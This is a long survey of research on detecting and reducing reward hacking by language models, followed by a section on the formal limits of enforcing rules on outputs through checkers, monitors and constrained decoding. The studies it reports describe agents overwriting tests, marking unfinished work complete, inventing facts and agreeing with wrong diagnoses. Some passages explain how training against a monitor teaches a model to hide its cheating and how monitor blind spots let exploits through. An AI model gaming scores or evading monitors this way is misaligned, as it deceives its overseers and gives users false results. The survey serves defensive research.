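- Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, had a small model match orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of listed orders marked complete, so it could raise the score by removing orders from the list or marking unfinished ones complete.
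- HackBench, which is part of *Aligning Autoresearch*, asks monitors to find the exact commands that constitute a hack in 169 long research runs. Most of the hacks are ones that the researchers inserted into honest runs.

| Material | Monitor | Cheating caught | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained problems with impossible tests | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 86–89% | Upper limit only |
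| Large projects with impossible tests | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 42–65% | Upper limit only |
| 5,021 responses from public datasets | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93% of all verdicts correct | 2.2% |
| Same | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93% of all verdicts correct | 3.5% |
| Same | GPT-5 Nano | 75% of all verdicts correct | 35.3% |
| Order matching | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 of 14 runs | 1 of 35 honest failures |
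| Long research runs | Claude Opus 5 | 73% of hacking commands | No honest runs included |
| Agent runs with system records | BenchShield, using Claude Opus 5 | 50 of 60 runs | 3 of 84 runs |

(The impossible tests give only an upper limit on false alarms because most of the flagged runs that Zhong and colleagues inspected on ordinary problems turned out to be real cheating.)

Hacks are harder to detect in long transcripts. The four strongest detectors that Quan and colleagues tested on every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on multi-step runs with tools than on the other material, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. HackBench transcripts have a median of over a million characters and 264 commands, and typically only one command is a hack. About 30 percent of the commands that Claude Opus 5 flagged in an average run were not hacks.

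A monitor's accuracy also depends on the evidence available to it. BenchShield gave no verdict in 18 of 144 cases and was right in 96 percent of the rest. A model that read only the transcript was right 36 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues had picked tasks on which a verdict requires evidence from the run, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks.

Honest failures can resemble cheating, since in both cases the score may be higher than the work deserves. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B caught 13 of the 14 exploits in the order-matching task but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 exploits. A check with two rules caught all 14 exploits with one false alarm, but Kezendirane had written the rules specifically for these exploits.

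A panel of three models judged whether the coding agents in the audit had attempted shortcuts, and it agreed with human annotators on 87.8 percent of runs. Such a figure can be misleading, because under ordinary instructions the audited agent attempted shortcuts in about 90 percent of its runs. A panel that flagged every run would have agreed with the annotators about as often. The panel's actual agreement on those runs was 95 percent. When the instructions forbade shortcuts and attempts became rare, agreement was between 77 and 89 percent. The three judges were also the same models as the three agents, so each helped grade its own work.

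### Penalties during training

A monitor used in training doesn't have to catch every cheat, as long as cheating earns less reward than honest work. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose tests it could overwrite. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests. In the standard setup, they subtracted 3 points whenever the monitor flagged a program.

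If the monitor judges both honest and dishonest programs correctly 90 percent of the time, overwriting the tests earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt with a 35 percent chance of success earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so honesty scores higher despite the false alarms. At a 20 percent success rate, the model's starting rate, both strategies would earn 0.8.

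This may be part of why easier problems reduced cheating. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hardest set of problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easiest set.

Real monitors did worse than this arithmetic suggests. Wong and colleagues tried a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. They set both to flag about 5 percent of honest work. Most runs with a penalty from either monitor still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors that made random errors, with accuracies of 70 and 90 percent, did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A real monitor's mistakes follow patterns that an optimizer can learn, so training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop.

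The researchers then made the monitors more sensitive, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. They also discarded outputs the probe flagged instead of penalizing them. In a medical chat environment, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes lowered the hacking rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing environment, where the model could score well by inventing facts, the improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 86 points and the improved probe by only 9.

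Other comparisons also favor penalties. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that all the methods it tested kept hacking below 20 percent, but only two preserved the model's real performance. One was a flat penalty for detected hacks, and the other was removing hacks from the examples used in earlier training. Both require a way to know the true result, which many real tasks lack.

How a penalty enters training also matters. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), using an internal monitor to adjust the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs, whereas most versions that put the monitor's score directly into the training loss eventually failed. In *HackTrace* (2026), a reward penalty based on the model's activations produced the lowest share of cheating among the methods compared.

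### Reducing the number of attempts

A detector has less to catch if the model rarely tries to cheat. Instructions and changes to the model's internal activations can both greatly affect how often it tries.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to work out the solution independently | Three open-weight coding agents | 60.7–90.1% (attempts) | 9.8–14.2% (attempts) |
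| Instruction to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Same | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Same | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Written principles against reward hacking | Qwen3.5-27B | 27% | 2% |
| Best steering vector | Qwen3.5-27B | 27% | 0% |

The first row comes from Ludwig and colleagues, the next four from Zhong and colleagues, and the last two from Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*.

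A steering vector is a fixed adjustment that the researchers add to the model's internal activations as it reasons. The best one also raised the share of ordinary problems the model solved from 75 to 82 percent. Meek and colleagues then tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations point far enough in a direction associated with hacking. Capping reduced hacking to 3 percent or less and disturbed the model less often than steering did.

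Telling the coding agents to work independently lowered their pass rates by up to 12.7 points on the 300 tasks, but many of their earlier passes had depended on shortcuts. On a second benchmark, where shortcuts had rarely succeeded, pass rates changed by between −5.6 and +4.7 points.

A few lines of text or a single vector can produce these large improvements, but they don't change what the score rewards. Even a cheating rate of 1 percent can be too high when an optimizer searches widely.

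### One exploit among a thousand candidates

Suppose an optimizer generates 1,000 candidates and submits the one with the highest score. Each candidate has a 1 percent chance of being an exploit, a monitor removes 90 percent of exploits, and any exploit outscores all honest work. Each candidate then has a 0.1 percent chance of being an exploit that gets past the monitor. If the monitor's errors are independent, there is a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance that at least one exploit gets past it and the optimizer submits an exploit.

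Rejection sampling with the same monitor would return an exploit only about 0.1 percent of the time, because it takes the first candidate that passes rather than the one with the highest score. Searching for a high score makes the monitor's rare errors the likely outcome.

| Candidates | Monitor catches 90% | Monitor catches 99% | Monitor catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
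| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

To keep the risk constant, the monitor's miss rate has to fall as fast as the number of candidates grows. Making exploits rarer has the same effect as lowering the miss rate, so an instruction that cut them from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would lower the risk from 63 percent to 10 percent. A sound restriction keeps the risk from the exploits it covers at zero, however many candidates there are.

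The calculation changes if the monitor's errors are correlated, as they often are. Kezendirane also tested an exploit that none of the prompts mentioned, in which the agent raised its completion rate by adding orders that weren't part of the task. Gemini usually described this correctly but never called it manipulation, either in the first 5 runs or in 25 more. It failed to do so even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

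Suppose all the exploits are of one kind, and the monitor has a 90 percent chance of always recognizing that kind and a 10 percent chance of never recognizing it. The risk then falls from 63 to 10 percent and stays there however many candidates the optimizer generates. But if the monitor has this blind spot, the optimizer selects an exploit nearly every time, and running the same monitor again doesn't help. The risk grows with the number of kinds, and with ten there is a 65 percent chance that the monitor has a blind spot for at least one.

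The example also assumes that exploits outscore honest work. If the two score equally well on average, the winner is an exploit only about 0.1 percent of the time. Pass-or-fail tests are an intermediate case, because all candidates that pass are tied. If 5 percent of honest candidates pass, about 50 honest candidates tie with an average of one undetected exploit, so a random choice among all that pass picks an exploit about 2 percent of the time. This figure rises on harder tasks because fewer honest candidates pass, and on the impossible tests only exploits pass.

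Reinforcement learning is less tolerant of scoring errors because it reinforces outputs that score above the average attempt, even if the best honest output scores higher. In the medical chat environment, the model learned to agree with a mistaken patient even though doing so received only half the reward for giving the right answer.

When only the winner matters, saving the most careful check for last reduces the risk with little work. Suppose a person examines the highest-scoring candidate that passes the monitor and, if it looks like an exploit, moves on to the next. If the person catches 95 percent of exploits, independently of the monitor, the risk falls from 63 to about 5 percent, and the person examines only about two candidates on average. Training would require far more checking, because every output that earns a reward can change the model. Each of Wong and colleagues' longer runs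 produced about 100,000 outputs.

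## When validity can be guaranteed at reasonable cost

A sound restriction would spare a designer this checking for the exploits it covers. But an exact restriction is impossible to build for some rules and would take far too long to run for others. Ensuring that the brackets in a text balance takes almost no computation, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever overwrite a particular file.

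### What no checker can decide

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning a property that only some programs have. It follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). For example, a perfect checker for the rule "never write to the boot sector", the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up, would solve the halting problem. Given any program, we could build a second one that runs the first in a simulator that can't reach the boot sector, then writes to the boot sector itself. The second program breaks the rule exactly when the first one stops, so checking the second would reveal whether the first stops. The same construction works for many other behaviors.

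Rice's theorem applies to languages that can express every computation. A designer can therefore avoid it by choosing a less expressive language, such as sLua, a game-scripting language that bans recursion and limits loops.

The alternative is to keep the full language and use a conservative check. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a checker meant to admit only programs that eventually stop. It can do this by admitting only programs that stop within 100 steps, but then it rejects a harmless program that needs 101.

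Even this check could take a lot of computation. A program can read at most 100 symbols in 100 steps, so the checker can simulate it on every possible input of that length. With two possible symbols, that is 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10³⁰. A more efficient checker would do less work on most programs, but a decidable rule can still take too much computation to enforce.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting programs

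A checker that reads a program in advance has to predict what it will do. A monitor instead follows the program as it runs and stops it just before it breaks the rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

- The rule judges each run of the program on its own.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
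- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called *safety properties*. They require that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second it blocks every send.

The rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever is not a safety property, because access could always come later. Adding a maximum waiting time turns it into one. A ban on leaking information isn't a safety property either. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret were different, and the monitor observes only one run. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, which may also block harmless runs.

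The requirement that all dirt the cleaning robot picks up must eventually reach the bin is not a safety property, but it becomes one if the dirt must get there within 20 steps. However, a monitor that can only switch the robot off will do so just before the deadline, and the dirt still won't be in the bin.

Hamlen and colleagues compare checking and monitoring with a third method, rewriting. A rewriter changes a program before it runs so the result always obeys a given rule. If the original program already obeyed the rule, the new one must behave the same way.

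| Rule | Check in advance | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never write to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behave as if a secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Stop on at least one input | No | No | No |

(The table shows which methods can enforce each rule without interfering with any program that obeys it.)

To enforce the secret-file rule, a monitor would have to compare the program's run with what the program would have done without the file, and it might have to wait forever for the two to match. A rewriter can leave the file out of every directory listing, without having to predict whether the program would have reacted to it. Similarly, if a repository's later history is removed before a coding agent starts work, nobody has to determine whether the agent would have copied the fix.

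Hamlen and colleagues also show that a monitor can't enforce every rule that meets Schneider's conditions. A monitor whose only response is to stop the program can't enforce a rule that the program must never stop. Other violations can be detected only when it is too late to prevent them. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. A program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program, and then the first one uses it again. By the time the monitor detects this, two programs already have the resource. To prevent it, the monitor would have to determine, at the time of the signal, whether the first program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable.

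Checking a program before it runs doesn't slow it down, but monitoring it while it runs usually does. Stopping a program halfway may also mean undoing what it has already done.

### How large a compiled rule gets

Rules about a fixed set of yes/no labels are always decidable, because a computer can in principle try every combination. What matters is how large the rule becomes after compilation and which questions the compiled form can answer quickly. Darwiche and Marquis rank more than a dozen forms on both counts. In one sequence of forms, each additional requirement can make the circuit much larger, and most of them make more questions fast:

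| Requirement added to the circuit | Questions that become fast |
|---|---|
| Decomposable | Is there a valid output? Is there still one after some labels are fixed? |
| Deterministic | How many valid outputs are there? Is every output valid? |
| Branches on one label at a time | None known |
| Uses the same order of labels on every path | Are two circuits equivalent? |
| Uses an order fixed in advance for all circuits | Does one rule imply another? |

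Masking and conditioning require different forms from this table. Masking only requires checking whether a valid output still exists after the choices made so far, so a decomposable circuit is enough. Conditioning requires a weighted count, and every form in the ranking that allows fast counting is deterministic.

Even the order in which a circuit reads the labels can change its size exponentially. Suppose a rule covers 20 pairs of labels, and the two labels in each pair must match. A circuit that reads the labels pair by pair has to store only one label at a time, and 60 branching points are enough. If it reads the first label of every pair before any of the second labels, it has to store all 20, which have 2²⁰ possible combinations, and it needs about 3.1 million branching points. With 40 pairs, the numbers are 120 and about 3.3 trillion.

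A designer who knows the rule can choose a good order here, but some rules have no compact form at all. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that no method can compile every rule into a compact form that allows a quick check of whether a valid output remains after some labels are fixed. The result assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of increasingly hard classes of problems, doesn't collapse, as most complexity theorists expect. Masking relies on this check, so for some rules it will stay slow however much work goes into compiling them.

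Adding a rule after discovering an exploit can also take a lot of time or memory. A computer can combine two circuits in polynomial time if they use the same fixed order, but combining many of them can still produce an enormous circuit. If the circuits are only decomposable, even two can't be combined quickly unless P = NP, meaning that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

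### Limits of tractable probabilistic models

Some totals can be computed quickly without a small circuit. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes functions that can be summed over any subset of their inputs in polynomial time, although these functions have no small circuit of the usual kind. The result holds if counting solutions is hard in general.

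For conditioning on a rule, though, this leaves less room for improvement than it seems. In the shelter example, conditioning required summing over the valid outputs with new weights for each photo. Broadrick and colleagues prove that if an idealized computer with exact real numbers can compute such sums efficiently for a function, whatever the weights, then the function has a small circuit. A designer who fails to find a compact circuit for a rule is therefore unlikely to find another efficient exact method that works for all weights.

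Circuits are also worse than neural networks at modeling language. A hidden Markov model, a simple kind of probabilistic circuit, predicts the next token with a weighted average of fixed distributions, one for each hidden state. A token can get more than half of the probability in this average only if it does in at least one of the fixed distributions, and each distribution can give that much to only one token. So in a model with 128 hidden states, at most 128 different tokens can ever get more than half of the probability, out of a vocabulary that may have 50,000.

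*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving a hidden Markov model the output layer of a neural network. On a small collection of text, the modified model matched a two-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. On a larger one, it did better than the original model but still worse than the Transformer. The change also removes the structure of sums and products that makes exact inference possible.

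Zhao and colleagues trace the rest of the gap to how circuits combine information. Many circuits split their variables in one fixed way, whereas a Transformer can connect different words in different texts. They prove that decomposable circuits without a fixed split can represent more distributions, but nobody yet knows how to train these circuits effectively. Giving up the fixed split would also make it harder to impose rules, because semantic probabilistic layers need that split to multiply a learned circuit by a constraint.

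### Three tasks for a language model

Three tasks that sound similar require very different amounts of computation: finding one valid text, guaranteeing that every text is valid, and sampling valid texts with exactly the probabilities of the conditioned model.

If a finite automaton describes the rule, finding a valid text only requires following the arrows from the starting state to an accepting one. A decoder can guarantee that every text is valid by using a length-budget mask. This takes little more work than finding one text, and it slowed generation by only a few percent in the function-calling tests.

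Exact sampling also requires *h*, the probability that the unmasked model would end up with a valid text. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* that computing *h* means adding up the probabilities of exponentially many continuations. This is true even when the rule is as simple as "the last token is *world*". With 20 tokens to go and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations, and there is no known shortcut for summing a language model's probabilities over them.

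A hidden Markov model does offer one, so several decoders use it to estimate *h*. The calculation works backward from the last token, finding the chance of a valid ending from each hidden state at each position.

The estimate can be poor, since hidden Markov models are often insensitive to the preceding text. In an example from Yidou-Weng and colleagues, changing "they fired the coach after just one" to "they fired the employee after just one" hardly affected the hidden Markov model's prediction of the next word. They instead use the language model's internal representation of the text to set the probabilities of the hidden states, and use the hidden Markov model only to predict future text. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10 to 15 percent overall and by 60 percent for the next token, and added 14 percent to decoding time.

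### Why counting strings is hard

Even with a hidden Markov model, the rule can make exact conditioning intractable. If every string is equally likely, finding the probability that a string is valid amounts to counting the valid strings. This is easy for a deterministic automaton, because each valid string follows exactly one path and paths are easy to count. In a nondeterministic automaton, a valid string can follow several paths, so counting paths can count the same string more than once.

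The animal shelter's rule shows how hard counting can be. A string of three bits records whether each of the labels "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" is true of a photo. The rule has four requirements: at least one label must be true, and for each of the three pairs, the two labels must not both be true. A nondeterministic automaton can accept exactly the strings that break the rule by guessing which requirement a string violates, then reading the string to check the guess.

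There are seven accepting paths. One is for 000, and each of the three pairs has two, because the third label can be true or false. These paths cover only five invalid strings, because 111 violates all three pair requirements and so has three paths. The other three of the eight possible strings are the valid outputs.

The same construction works for any logical rule made up of a list of such requirements, and the automaton grows only in proportion to the number of requirements times the number of labels. A fast method for counting the strings that a nondeterministic automaton accepts would therefore also count the solutions of any such rule, so the counting problem is #P-hard. It is also in #P, because each accepted string is easy to check, and is therefore #P-complete. Finding a single accepted string is still trivial.

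Converting the automaton to a deterministic one removes the double counting but can make it enormous. Suppose the 20th token from the end of a text must be one of several keywords. A nondeterministic automaton needs about 20 states, because it can start a separate branch at each keyword and count the tokens that follow. A deterministic one has to track which of the last 20 tokens were keywords, because the text could end at any point, and that takes about a million states.

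### A polynomial-time approximation

In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) avoid the conversion by estimating the total. They first train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. Their algorithm then works backward from the end of the text, storing a random sample of valid endings for each combination of automaton state and hidden state.

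To build the sample for an earlier position, the algorithm puts each possible next token in front of the stored endings. The same ending may then appear several times through different automaton states. The algorithm ranks the states and keeps the ending only under the highest-ranked state that accepts it, so in the shelter example it would keep 111 on just one of its three paths. It estimates the total by dividing the sample size by the sampling rate. For example, if it keeps one ending in 100 and has 30 left, it estimates a total of 3,000. It weights the endings by their probability under the hidden Markov model, and takes medians over repeated estimates to limit the effect of unlucky samples.

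A user chooses a tolerance *ε* and a failure probability *δ*. Sun and Meel prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the estimated chance of a valid ending is within a factor of 1 ± *ε* of the exact value for the hidden Markov model at every step of a given text. The running time grows with the square of the text's length, the cube of the number of automaton states and 1/*ε*². Doubling the number of states therefore makes the computation take up to eight times as long, whereas the size of the deterministic version of the automaton can grow exponentially.

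The test of the method used 500 writing tasks with rules that are hard for deterministic automata, such as "some keyword appears on both sides of the word *and*". Texts could be up to 64 tokens long, and GPT-5.6 Luna graded the valid ones from 1 to 4.

| Method | Valid texts out of 500 | Average time | Quality of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no constraint | 306 | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
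| Gemma-4-E2B, no constraint | 227 | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Gemma-4-E2B with an ordinary mask | 500 | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-E2B with Ctrl-G (deterministic automaton) | 217 | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Gemma-4-E2B with Sun and Meel's method | 500 | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

The method takes about 11 times as long as an ordinary mask and produces clearly better text. In one case, the model using the mask wrote "end" dozens of times before satisfying the rule near the length limit.

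Sun and Meel attribute Ctrl-G's slightly higher quality score to its exact calculation. But the scores cover only the tasks that each method completed, and Ctrl-G failed mostly on the larger rules, so its score may be higher because the tasks it completed were easier.

The proven bound on the whole distribution is much weaker than the bound on each step. For a text of *n* tokens, it limits the total variation distance to *n* times *ε*. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts, so it can never exceed 1. With 64 tokens and the *ε* of 0.1 used in the experiments, the bound is 6.4, which guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require an *ε* of about 0.0016 and up to 4,096 times as much computation, which could turn 28 seconds into more than a day.

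In practice, the estimates were much better than the theorem requires. Sun and Meel could compute exact values for 232 of the 500 tasks, and the largest relative error among those was about 0.003. If errors were that small everywhere, the same formula would give a distance of about 0.2 for the longest texts. But the tasks that allow an exact calculation are probably easier.

Both bounds compare the method with decoding guided by an exact calculation on the hidden Markov model, and they don't limit how much that model differs from the language model.

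### Grammars

Context-free grammars require more computation. Sun and Meel note that a polynomial-time algorithm can now approximate the number of strings such a grammar generates, but its running time grows with the 57th power of the text's length. For a 10-token text, that factor alone is 10⁵⁷.

Most computer languages don't need anything this general. Formats like JSON and SQL often have an *LR(k) grammar*, which lets a parser read text from left to right with a single stack and no guessing. For these grammars, *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) shows how to compute the exact probability of a valid ending under a hidden Markov model in polynomial time.

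Turning such a grammar into a finite automaton would require a state for every possible stack, and the number of stacks grows exponentially with their height. Scribner and colleagues avoid this by handling one stack symbol at a time. If three brackets are open, the innermost must close first, after some number of tokens, and the other two must close in the tokens that remain. The algorithm stores the probability of closing each kind of symbol in each possible number of tokens, then combines these probabilities for any given stack.

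| Form of the rule | Guaranteeing valid texts | Exact conditioning of a hidden Markov model | Exact conditioning of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | Polynomial | Polynomial | Intractable |
| Nondeterministic automaton | Polynomial | #P-hard | Intractable |
| LR(k) grammar | Polynomial | Polynomial | Intractable |
| Any logical formula | NP-hard | #P-hard | Intractable |

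(NP-hard means at least as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The times are for texts of limited length and depend on the size of the rule in the form given.)

### What survives approximation

An algorithm can approximate the distribution and still guarantee validity. At the last token, Sun and Meel's algorithm tests directly whether the automaton accepts the text, rather than estimating. A bad estimate can make an awkward text more likely than a good text, and a very unlucky one could leave the decoder with no token to choose, but the decoder can't finish an invalid text.

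Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once, can also be guaranteed to produce valid output, but this requires a different method. Masking each position separately doesn't work. If a text must be a number, both "1." and ".1" are valid, but a model that chooses the two characters independently could write "..".

In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) instead sample, at every step, a whole text that satisfies the automaton. If the automaton is deterministic, each step samples from exactly the right conditioned distribution, but the distribution produced by the whole sequence of steps is still approximate because conditioning the full process is intractable. If the automaton is nondeterministic, even the individual steps are approximate, because texts with more accepting paths become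 more likely. The final text is valid in every case. On one set of function-calling tasks, the method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, a diffusion model, from 63.9 to 71.5 percent when the model chose its most likely answers, and from 22.3 to 69.0 percent when it sampled at random. The method added less than 5 percent to the running time.

These methods still guarantee validity because, unlike a layer built on a compressed circuit, they approximate only the probabilities and apply the rule exactly. Repeated sampling with an exact check also applies the rule exactly, but may not produce a valid output in the time available. Dang and Ermon raise this objection to earlier methods that impose grammars on diffusion models by rejecting invalid proposals, since the model may very rarely propose a valid one.

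## What restriction costs in expressiveness and learning

A restriction that takes little time to enforce can still worsen an optimizer's results. It may exclude some acceptable outputs, or allow them only after an awkward rewrite. It may also allow everything the designer wants, but in a form that is harder to learn or search.

Researchers can measure the first two losses by trying to fit outputs people have already produced into the restricted space. Measuring the third requires training similar models on two versions of the same space, and the closest such comparisons come from chemistry.

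### How many existing statistical models fit the safe rules

Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 distinct models written in Stan, the language that their SafeStan checker restricts. A language model tried to translate each one into a form that SafeStan accepts. It labeled the Stan models "as is" if they needed no change, "minor" if a mechanical rewrite was enough, and "major" if they needed more.

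| Source | Models | As is | Minor | Major | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Betancourt's case studies | 302 | 183 | 82 | 37 | 88% |
| *Bayesian Data Analysis* textbook | 14 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 79% |
| ForestDB | 101 | 20 | 37 | 44 | 56% |
| Stan's example models | 538 | 82 | 202 | 254 | 53% |
| Talks at StanCon | 61 | 7 | 25 | 29 | 52% |
| PosteriorDB | 147 | 14 | 58 | 75 | 49% |
| Total | 1,163 | 315 | 406 | 442 | 62% |

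Betancourt's case studies make up a quarter of the collection and raise the overall figure from 53 to 62 percent.

More than half of the usable models needed a rewrite to fit SafeStan. For example, SafeStan doesn't let a program observe data inside a loop, so a loop that handles one data point at a time has to become a single statement about the whole list. Every parameter also needs exactly one stated prior. Stan treats a probability with no stated prior as uniform between 0 and 1, but SafeStan requires the programmer to write this down. Neither change affects what the statistical model means, but a language model that learned from ordinary Stan code will tend to write the rejected forms until it learns SafeStan's rules.

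Flat priors blocked 164 of the other 442 models, more than any other obstacle. A flat prior treats every number from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible, so its total is infinite and it isn't a probability distribution. A model with a flat prior can still give sensible estimates, but it has no valid marginal likelihood. If marginal likelihood is the reward, SafeStan is right to reject these models, and counting them as a loss would be misleading.

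Karwowski and colleagues suggest replacing flat priors with very wide proper ones. This is easy to do, but somebody has to choose the width, and the width affects the score. If the data show that a parameter is close to zero, a uniform prior from −10,000 to 10,000 gives a tenth of the marginal likelihood (2.3 nats less) that a uniform prior from −1,000 to 1,000 does, even though the two lead to practically the same estimates.

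Another 40 models were mixtures. Stan has no built-in command for these, so people write them with the scoring command that SafeStan bans. The idealized safe language already includes mixtures, so adding them to SafeStan is only an engineering task. Together, proper priors and a mixture command would make a projected 925 of the 1,163 models usable, or 79.5 percent.

The 109 models with custom observation rules are a more serious loss. They include models of mark-recapture studies of animals, survival times censored by the end of a study, and topics in documents. Many of these have proper likelihoods, but the modelers had to compute them by hand and add them to the score. A syntax check can't distinguish such a term from an unearned bonus. SafeStan would need a trusted built-in command for each family, and someone would have to verify that each one describes a proper distribution.

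The labels are more reliable for the usable models than for the rejected ones. The researchers ran each usable model in both ordinary Stan and SafeStan and confirmed that the results matched. They had no such test for the 442 rejected models, and the language model may have overlooked a simple rewrite for some of them.

The 62 percent may also err in the other direction, by including some rewrites that a designer wouldn't want to allow. In the prompt's own example of a minor change, a program averages the data before observing them, which SafeStan forbids. The suggested fix adds a second copy of the data as an unprotected input and averages that instead. This is harmless in the example because the program never uses the average, but freely readable copies would bring back the hack of reading a coin flip before "predicting" it. An optimizer couldn't exploit this if the designer fixes the inputs,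 as Karwowski and colleagues did in training.

An optimizer needs only one good model for each dataset, not every existing model. Excluding a model matters little if the safe language contains a close equivalent, but it could matter a lot if the data come from marked animals and the language can't describe them. Comparing the best safe model with the best unrestricted one on many datasets would measure this effect directly, but the compatibility study doesn't do that.

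### Two notations for molecules

SMILES, which dates from 1988, writes a molecule as a string of characters. Pentane, a chain of five carbon atoms, is `CCCCC`. Cyclohexane, a ring of six, is `C1CCCCC1`, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. Parentheses enclose side branches, and `=` and `#` stand for double and triple bonds. A string is invalid if a ring or parenthesis never closes, or if an atom has more bonds than its chemistry allows.

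SELFIES, which followed in 2020, has no invalid strings. It marks the start of a branch or ring with a special token and reads the next token as a number giving its length, so branches and rings need no closing symbol. If a string specifies more bonds than an atom can form, the decoder reduces them. For example, `[F][=C][=C][#N]` specifies a double bond to fluorine, which can form only one bond, so the decoder makes it a single bond. It also reduces the triple bond to nitrogen to a double bond. The result, `FC=C=N`, is a valid molecule.

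The paper that introduced SELFIES argues that it lets any search method or neural network work with molecules without special machinery to avoid errors. One random change to the SMILES string for MDMA, a small drug molecule, gave a valid result only 26.6 percent of the time, while with SELFIES the result was always valid. This is a strong argument for using SELFIES in genetic algorithms, which search by making random changes. The researchers also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses molecules into a continuous space, and found over a hundred times as many distinct molecules in that space with SELFIES as with SMILES.

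SELFIES can also express nearly everything that SMILES can. Its creators converted 72 million known molecules to SELFIES and back. Comparing the two notations therefore mostly measures the third loss, the difficulty of learning.

Both notations have trouble with some molecules, though, because they describe bonds between pairs of atoms. *Representing Molecules with Algebraic Data Types* (Goldstein and March, 2025) gives the example of ferrocene, in which an iron atom sits between two rings of five carbons and shares electrons with all ten. A chemist can write ten ordinary iron–carbon bonds, which miscounts the electrons, or two abstract bonds, which don't show which atoms the iron is bonded to.

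Goldstein and March instead describe a molecule as a typed data structure in which a pool of electrons can spread over several pairs of atoms. In benzene, each pair of neighboring carbons has its own two electrons, and all six pairs share a pool of six more. Each pair therefore has three electrons, or one and a half bonds, which is the standard value. The structure also includes explicit validity rules that a program can check. A restricted space can thus be more expressive than the one it replaces, although Goldstein and March offer a reference implementation and haven't yet trained a generator on it.

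### When invalid outputs help

Michael Skinnider, a researcher at Ludwig Princeton, challenged the case for SELFIES in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* (2024). He trained language models on molecules written in SMILES or SELFIES and compared their outputs. According to *Ludwig Link*, the newsletter of his institute, Ludwig Cancer Research, he found that enforcing validity hampers learning and limits how much of chemical space a model explores. His explanation is that invalid strings tend to be ones to which the model gave a low likelihood, so discarding them removes many of its worst outputs.

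Suppose 90 percent of the strings a model generates are realistic molecules and 10 percent are mistakes. If nine out of ten mistakes are invalid SMILES strings, a parser discards those, and mistakes make up only about 1 percent of the remaining molecules. With a notation that turns every mistake into a valid molecule, they remain 10 percent of the output. Masking a language model can do similar damage by forcing a text that started badly to end validly.

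SELFIES differs from SMILES in several ways, so Skinnider also tested this explanation by removing the valence rules, which limit how many bonds an atom can form. The tokens stayed the same, but strings could now describe impossible molecules. After he discarded those, the rest resembled the training data more closely than ordinary SELFIES output did. This is good evidence that automatic repair is part of the problem.

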